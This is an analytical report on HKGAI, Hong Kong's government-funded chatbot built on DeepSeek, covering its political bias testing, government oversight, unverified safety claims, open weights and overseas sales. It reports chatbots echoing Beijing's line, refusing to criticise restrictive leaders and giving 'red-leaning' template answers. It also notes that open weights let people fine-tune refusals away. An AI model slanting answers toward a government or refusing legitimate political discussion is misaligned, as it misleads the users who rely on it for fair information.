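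This would be an improvement on DeepSeek. Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's chatbot echoed Beijing's line on the 2019 protests and Taiwan when Hong Kong Free Press tested it. But a falling refusal rate doesn't show that the answers are fair, because a model can answer every question and lean the same way each time. Han and colleagues checked for this and classed 13% of HKGAI-V1's responses as "red-leaning" ideological templates without retrieval, and none with it. The result with retrieval is still weak evidence, because the developer used its own evaluators and hasn't published the questions.

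The test suggests that retrieval and its safety checks provide much of the model's protection on political subjects. Han and colleagues found that without them the model failed to stay within safety, ethical or legal "red lines", so anyone using the bare model would lose that protection. They also write that DeepSeek's original training "predetermined" the model's "inherent biases", and that the effect of fine-tuning on local data is uncertain.

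Political caution is also common in chatbots elsewhere. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported on a study which found that major AI models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. The developer in Hong Kong has an added reason for caution, because the guideline it helped write makes providers responsible for "inappropriate" output.

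### The government as funder, user and overseer

Civil servants first used HKGAI's technology through HKPilot, a tool for drafting and processing documents. At first the trial covered only the innovation bureau, which didn't answer the Associated Press's questions about what the model did, according to ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool*. Guo put the number of staff taking part at about 1,000 in February 2025 and 20,000 by early June. They came from about 70 departments, which were also helping to train the model, Sun Dong said in Liu's *Hong Kong government to use local ChatGPT-style AI tool powered by DeepSeek*. These figures show how many people had access, but don't measure how often they used the tool or whether their work improved.

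Guo told Lu that the "cleverest part" of the government's approach was becoming the first trial user. Officials gave feedback on well-defined tasks to HKGAI, which was making improvements every month. He added that research centres left to themselves might chase academic results and neglect users. This is a good argument for a document tool, because an official who asks for a summary of a report can easily tell whether the summary is any good.

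The argument is much weaker for a model that is supposed to express the public's values. Officials are a narrow sample of the public, and since early 2021 they have all had to declare allegiance to the Hong Kong government. The government also has an interest in how a chatbot describes its policies. It paid for the centre, whose costs Sun put at about HK$235 million in April 2025, according to The Star's *Hong Kong’s HKChat raises AI expectations as 90,000 users join app* (2025). It also writes the guidance that applies to the product.

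Guo replies that government oversight keeps profit motives from steering the model. That is a real advantage, since a company may tune a chatbot to keep people talking or to favour its partners, but it doesn't answer the objection about political influence. The project also has ties to business. Guo said in November 2025 that the centre would rely on donations from then on and was working with the brokerage Futu to add financial information to HKChat. One of the centre's known donors is a property developer, and housing is one of the subjects on which Guo wants the model to reflect public opinion. There is no evidence that the donors have influenced any answers, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such influence.

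As a partial remedy, Han and colleagues propose that a later model, HKGAI-V2, have an independent oversight board of "diverse local stakeholders" and a written constitution based on local law and social norms. A public constitution would at least let residents see which values the developers had chosen. The board's influence would depend on who appointed it and whether it could publish its findings.

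### Claims of safety and outside tests

Two days after launching HKGAI-V1 in February 2025, Sun said it ranked "number one in the world" for safety. He was answering a question about whether the tool might leak government data. According to Yau, *Hong Kong’s DeepSeek-powered AI tool ranks first in world for safety*, he cited a test by a local company but didn't name the company or release its report. It isn't clear whether the company tested for leaks, harmful answers or something else, or which models it compared.

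HKGAI's own figures give little support for such a broad claim. ChatGPT gave safe answers more often than HKGAI-V1 in typical scenarios, and both rivals resisted tricks better. On SafeLawBench, a test of legal safety, GPT-4o scored 80.3% and HKGAI-V1 80.0%. Han and colleagues admit in their discussion that HKGAI-V1 had no decisive lead on this test, although they say earlier that it had the highest score. The company may have run a different test that HKGAI-V1 did win, but only the unpublished report could show that.

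Sun later told legislators that HKGAI would invite outside experts to audit its systems before HKChat opened to the public, according to The Standard's *HK produced AI chatbot HKChat to be launched this year*. He spoke of testing cybersecurity and stability, which have little to do with values. No published audit is known. HKChat came out in November 2025, and Xinhua reported that 500,000 people registered within 40 days.

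There is also no known independent test of how HKGAI-V1 or HKChat answers political questions. SafeLawBench and the test of local knowledge aren't independent, because Guo co-authored both. Outside testing is feasible. When DeepSeek became popular in January 2025, Lin, a reporter at the South China Morning Post, put three questions about Hong Kong, including one on the 2019 unrest, to it and two American chatbots. Researchers have since built much larger tests for the mainland's concerns. *ABench* (2026) tests 16 models on values specific to Chinese culture, using 2,895 questions written by experts, and finds significant gaps in how well current training instils them.

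A fair test for Hong Kong would use published questions and have people from different political camps grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It would also need to cover HKGAI-V3, since the published scores are for a model that HKGAI has replaced.

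## Chinese open-weight models and Hong Kong's place between China and the West

In August 2024, a month after OpenAI's block on Hong Kong and mainland China took effect, Global Times asked Guo how much the block mattered. He said he hadn't paid it much attention. He added that OpenAI's work might offer some inspiration, but that researchers shouldn't take shortcuts, and that outside restrictions could even leave them freer to think for themselves. He cited DJI, the drone maker that Wang Tao founded with HKUST's support, which had no earlier company to copy.

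Guo also said there was no need to compare China's AI with America's, because the field doesn't advance along a single line, though he did rank China second in the world for computing power. He said people should stop blaming every problem on a shortage of it. He thought China's main weakness was innovation, especially in basic science, and that both Hong Kong and the mainland trailed Silicon Valley. He said China led the world in generative AI patents, with more than 38,000 applications in a decade, six times the American total, but added that patents weren't necessarily connected with innovation.

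Computing power mattered more to him once his centre had a product to run. In July 2025 he told Lu that HKGAI-V1 essentially needed available computing power and the money to buy it. The two statements are compatible because a good research idea may need few chips, while a public chatbot needs many.

He said Hong Kong's advantages were its ability to gather talent quickly and its few barriers to international exchange. He added that its researchers were less inclined to follow fashions. The city has fewer barriers for people than for products. Researchers from most countries can visit easily, but OpenAI had just blocked access from Hong Kong, and American export controls on advanced chips cover the city as well as the mainland.

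### What DeepSeek changed

In the same interview, Guo said he thought researchers had to keep rebuilding the foundation and solving its problems, or China would always be catching up. He rejected the popular view that once a few leading companies have built a general model, nobody else needs to. HKGAI had almost finished its own foundation model at the time. Six months later it launched HKGAI-V1, which it had built on DeepSeek's model instead.

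Guo could defend the switch by pointing to his own remark that it was dull and wasteful for everyone to repeat a mature technique, since DeepSeek's open weights let a small centre avoid doing that. But DeepSeek now researches the foundation and HKGAI adapts it, which is closer to the view Guo had rejected than to the one he had defended.

At the launch in February 2025, Guo said HKGAI had achieved the "localization and internationalization of DeepSeek", in China Daily's paraphrase. HKGAI's tests of Cantonese and local knowledge give some support to the localization claim. The internationalization claim is harder to understand, because anyone abroad could already download DeepSeek's model, whereas HKGAI-V1 was on trial inside the Hong Kong government. Jamie Liu reported in The Standard that Sun Dong hoped the platform would eventually serve tens of millions of overseas Chinese, so Guo may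 have been describing an ambition.

By July 2025 he was presenting HKGAI and DeepSeek as partners. He told Lu that the two teams were often in technical contact and that HKUST's doctoral graduates had played a critical part in DeepSeek's low-cost models. About 90% of the university's doctoral students in recent years had come from the mainland, and many went back to work there. This is good evidence of Hong Kong's links with mainland AI, but little evidence of its links with the West.

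Guo used the partnership to argue against thinking of AI as a race. He said the idea of a single "best development route" was a fallacy that fed an untenable discussion of regional and global rivalry. He preferred the image of "a hundred flowers in bloom". His argument has some merit. If developers want different things from AI, one can succeed without the others losing, and a developer who doesn't feel behind has less reason to skimp on safety testing.

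The argument has two problems. Many companies and governments believe they are in a race, and they will act on that belief whether or not it is a fallacy. Local models may also be less varied than they look. Those for Hong Kong, Jakarta and Nairobi could respond differently but still be built on the same DeepSeek model and share any flaw in it.

### Open source as an end in itself

Guo discussed the rivalry again in an August 2026 interview with Shanghai Observer (上观新闻), the news site of the Shanghai party newspaper Jiefang Daily. He expected competition between China and the United States to continue in the short term and didn't think this was bad, as long as each side tried to catch up with the other rather than hold it back. He said the two countries had started from different places, and that China treated open source as an end rather than a means because it saw AI as the common wealth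 of humanity. He said this might make the United States think again.

This description of Chinese companies' motives is too generous. Publishing a model also wins users and outside developers, which can be worth more to a challenger than licence fees. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that open release and making money were compatible, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. He said the company was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open, a hedge that suggests it does not treat openness purely as an end. American companies have published open-weight models too, so the countries differ in degree.

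It is unclear whether HKGAI has openly released its own model. In February 2025 Liu reported that HKGAI-V1 would "soon be made open-source for local residents and developers". About a month later, Davis wrote in *Raising the potential of AI* that it was already open source and could therefore run on consumer-grade hardware. The full model can't, because its 685 billion parameters take up about 685 gigabytes at one byte each, while a top consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. No public release of HKGAI-V1's weights is known.

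The same confusion surrounds its successor, HKGAI-V3. Li (2026), in *Hong Kong updates its first homegrown AI model*, reported that the developers said the model itself would become open source under the name ClawNet. HKGAI's press release, which Finet reproduces, applies the words "open source" only to ClawNet, and describes it as a way for companies and research institutions to build their own agents. The press release is more likely to be right about HKGAI's own product, in which case the centre has published software for agents but not its language model.

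Guo is not known to have discussed whether open weights are safe. His comments on open release concern cost, reach and shared benefit. The main safety objection to publishing weights is that it can't be undone. Once people have copies, they can fine-tune away the model's refusals, and the developer can't see what they do with it or withdraw it if it is dangerous. The arguments for publication are that outsiders can test the model properly and that a government can run it on its own servers without sending documents to the developer.

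HKGAI's work illustrates both a benefit and a risk of open weights. It could adapt DeepSeek's model to Hong Kong only because the weights were public. HKGAI-V1 refused sensitive political questions far less often than DeepSeek-V3, and someone else could use similar methods to stop a model from refusing to help with weapons. If released, HKGAI-V1's weights would also come without the safety checks in its retrieval system. That would be a reasonable justification for withholding them, but HKGAI hasn't given it.

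The objection should trouble Guo more than most people, given what else he said in August 2026. Asked about his popular science book *碳硅纪元* ("The Carbon-Silicon Era"), he said that humans used to be the only subject in their civilisation, but that intelligent machines, which he called silicon-based life, were now a second. He cited the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who described life as creating local order against the general drift towards disorder, and concluded that any system able to create such order is a form of life. But a refrigerator also creates local order, so the definition is far too broad. His conclusion also differs greatly from his 2023 argument that AI is a tool that people might misuse. If machines are a new form of life that will evolve alongside people, as he expects, publishing one irrevocably is a bigger decision than publishing a tool.

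### Sovereign AI

HKGAI describes its models as "sovereign", which usually means that the country or city using the AI controls its models, computing power, data and rules. Guo described sovereign AI in a talk at the WAIC UP! summit on 16 January 2026 as having five parts, in gmt8press' paraphrase: the large model, computing infrastructure, control of data, a structure for governing the system, and the ability to deliver public services. He called it a component of a city's new digital infrastructure.

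Only gmt8press is known to have reported the talk in detail. *John Lee outlines AI strategy at inaugural WAIC Up summit* (Wang, 2026), China Daily's report on the event, does not mention Guo. There is better evidence that he held similar views a few months earlier. *Hong Kong urged to develop into world-class AI city* (Wang, 2025) reports his remarks at HKUST's October 2025 forum on AI governance and culture. Guo said the government was financing research institutions to develop "regionally sovereign" AI, with sovereignty over data, models and hardware. He also wanted Hong Kong to become a Chinese AI city with close connections to the world.

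In January he argued that Hong Kong was the right place to try sovereign AI because it was small but complete, with a sound legal system, several languages and mature government. He said it could test the idea in public services and larger places could learn from its experience. The city is convenient for such a test because one government runs most of the services, and HKGAI can watch officials in about 70 departments use the same tools.

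It is less clear how far the results would transfer. HKGAI-V1 is local largely because of its Cantonese data, Hong Kong annotators and documents about Hong Kong's public services, which are of little use in Jakarta. HKGAI could reuse its methods there, but it would have to collect new data, choose new annotators and decide whose values the model should follow. Guo's idea of alignment includes compliance with local regulations, so in a country that bans criticism of its rulers, a well-aligned model in his sense might refuse to criticise them.

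### HKGAI-V3 and selling abroad

HKGAI announced in May 2026 that its next model would run on Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910C, as well as mainstream ones. According to Observatory Agent Phenomenology, a digest of AI news, Guo confirmed at a Tsinghua alumni event in Hong Kong that the team had started from DeepSeek V4 and again used full-parameter fine-tuning. Shen described the launch on 3 June in *Hong Kong launches DeepSeek-based AI model designed to run on domestic chips*, an article for the South China Morning Post. By then HKGAI was looking to commercialise its products and export Chinese AI.

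The launch centred on Agent Workshop, a platform where an agent takes a user's command, splits it into tasks, uses other software and produces the result. Guo said it had run for 28 hours without interruption to write a research report. HKGAI called this an almost hundredfold increase, which implies that the previous version ran for about 17 minutes. HKGAI's release includes the running time but no information about the quality of the report.

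In his speech, Guo said technical benchmarks were no longer enough for judging a model and that localisation and security compliance made the real difference. A high score on a general test is indeed weak evidence of how a model would handle a Hong Kong tenancy dispute. But localisation and compliance also need measuring, and the release contains no scores for either. Guo's idea of whom the model should resemble had also changed. In 2025 he wanted answers that reflected the public's common sense, whereas he said HKGAI-V3 was to be the model that best understands how Hong Kong's "government and enterprise think and operate".

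HKGAI planned to sell abroad with the international arms of China's three big telecoms operators. It calls part of the plan "token overseas expansion". Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes, and providers commonly charge customers by the token for using a model and the computers that run it. In October Guo told 谢 that the centre had launched such a service for countries in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, with mainland companies as partners. He said his team could adapt mainland technology for Hong Kong and also help Chinese AI take root around the world. 谢 added that the team was going beyond ordinary commercial export because it wanted to help developing countries build up their own AI research.

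### Whether a model built on DeepSeek can be sovereign

Guo's five parts make a useful checklist for HKGAI-V3 and the system around it:

| Part | What Hong Kong controls | What it gets from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The fine-tuning and the applications | DeepSeek's foundation model |
| Computing power | Local data centres, with 5,000 petaflops in all by Sun's count in January 2026 | Chips from Huawei and other suppliers |
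| Data | Local text and annotators' corrections | Whatever DeepSeek used to train the foundation |
| Governance | Local statutes and guidelines | A few mainland laws that apply in the city |
| Public services | HKPilot, HKChat and their users | The model and chips that run them |

The best argument for calling HKGAI-V3 sovereign is that DeepSeek can't cut off HKGAI's use of the model. HKGAI has the weights and can keep running and altering them for as long as it has suitable chips. OpenAI's models, by contrast, ran on the company's own servers, so it could cut Hong Kong off.

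The protection covers only the models HKGAI already has. HKGAI moved from DeepSeek's R1 to V4 in about 16 months. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its models, HKGAI would have to find another open model or fall behind. Training its own foundation model would be difficult for HKGAI, whose director says it relies on donations. HKGAI also has limited control over what DeepSeek put into the model, including the inherited biases that Han and colleagues acknowledge.

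A DeepSeek model on Huawei chips is domestic at almost every level for China as a whole, but for Hong Kong it replaces dependence on American companies with dependence on mainland ones. Sun seemed untroubled by this at the 2025 launch, where he said the collaboration with DeepSeek exemplified "one country, two systems". Guo's phrase "regionally sovereign" could refer to either China or Hong Kong, but his claim of sovereignty over models and hardware is true only for China.

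In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use in building competitors. One US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

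If the accusation is accurate, HKGAI-V3 may owe something to American models as well as to DeepSeek. That hardly affects the practical case for sovereignty, since HKGAI could still run the model. It does more to weaken Guo's 2024 suggestion that restrictions free people to think for themselves. DeepSeek, which did excellent work despite limits on its chips, is a weaker example of this if it was also learning from the models of the companies that had shut China out. But distillation doesn't explain everything, since a developer still needs good engineering to train a strong model cheaply. Guo is not known to have responded to the accusations.

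Sovereignty is a bigger problem for the plan to sell abroad. A foreign government could get the same protection as HKGAI by downloading DeepSeek's weights. Buying tokens would protect it much less, because whoever runs the servers could cut it off, as OpenAI did to Hong Kong in 2024. HKGAI could avoid this by installing the whole system on the customer's own machines and training local staff to modify it, and Guo's talk of building up local research suggests this approach.

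### A launch pad and a meeting place

HKGAI announced an overseas strategy in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China was launching the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Representatives of 29 countries had also signed an action plan on AI cooperation. 香港商報's *HKGAI 發布AI大模型出海戰略* (2026) reports that HKGAI would work within both the organisation and the plan, and offer countries customised "AI city" systems. It would also help build safety governance by sharing information on cyber threats, preventing misuse and making AI easier to explain. HKGAI called Hong Kong a "super-connector" between China and the world.

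In August, Guo called Hong Kong a bridgehead for Chinese technology going overseas. Shanghai would supply the technology and Hong Kong would take it international. HKUST students were already spending their second year as interns at more than 30 AI companies in Shanghai, and companies such as MiniMax were raising international capital by listing in Hong Kong. The government had the same idea, and the city's finance chief, Paul Chan, called Hong Kong a "launch pad" for AI firms (Li, 2026, *Hong Kong can serve as a ‘launch pad’ for AI firms*).

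All of this flows out of China. A bridge would also bring Western models, safety research and criticism into China, and Guo has said little about that. He does have a commercial case. Ip (2026) pointed out in *Hong Kong's AI push needs a broader vision and more realistic goals* that the city is unlikely to outspend Silicon Valley or outscale Shenzhen and doesn't need to. Adapting other people's models and selling the result is a sensible niche for a city with lawyers, bankers and speakers of several languages.

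Others want Hong Kong to act as an intermediary between the two sides. Tong (2026) argued in *Hong Kong can take the regulatory high road amid US-China AI decoupling* that it could bridge the two countries' diverging AI systems. The University of Hong Kong has gone furthest in trying to do this. According to *Hong Kong Global AI Governance Hub*, the university's hub aims to train policymakers in Asia and the wider developing world, seeks rules that go beyond "strictly Western-centric or Sino-centric paradigms", and promotes dialogue between China and the United States. In April 2026 the hub's news page reported a closed-door roundtable of policymakers, academics and executives, whose three themes included AI safety across borders.

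The university held a public conference just before the roundtable, with 38 speakers and more than 400 participants. A Harvard law professor and a Tsinghua dean discussed technology governance there. The University of Hong Kong's *Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026* describes the city as a possible platform for exchange between different legal and intellectual traditions. The university has interests too. It wants to promote Hong Kong, and the chief executive of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, took part in the opening dialogue, but the university's hub is not selling a model.

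A host can have a stake in the subject under discussion. Switzerland exports weapons and still hosts disarmament talks. Guests mainly need to trust that the host will invite people from all sides, let them speak freely and keep confidences. Even if HKGAI never sold anything, the 2020 national security law would make it harder for Hong Kong to earn that trust, because the law punishes "collusion" with foreign forces and a visiting official or researcher may wonder what that covers.

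HKGAI's exports also create a narrower conflict of interest. If a Hong Kong forum discussed whether governments should restrict open-weight models, or require independent tests before buying foreign AI, HKGAI would gain or lose money depending on the answer. Guo, its director, is also provost of HKUST, which hosts one of the city's main forums on AI governance. He has been fairly open about which side he is on, and has asked for a Chinese AI city with global connections. The word "neutral" is not his. DataYuan's *Waking Up to the Future* (2026) says the January summit's organisers were presenting Hong Kong as a "neutral launchpad". HKUST could reduce the conflict by having people with no stake in HKGAI choose the forum's topics and speakers, and by declaring HKGAI's interest whenever its products come up.
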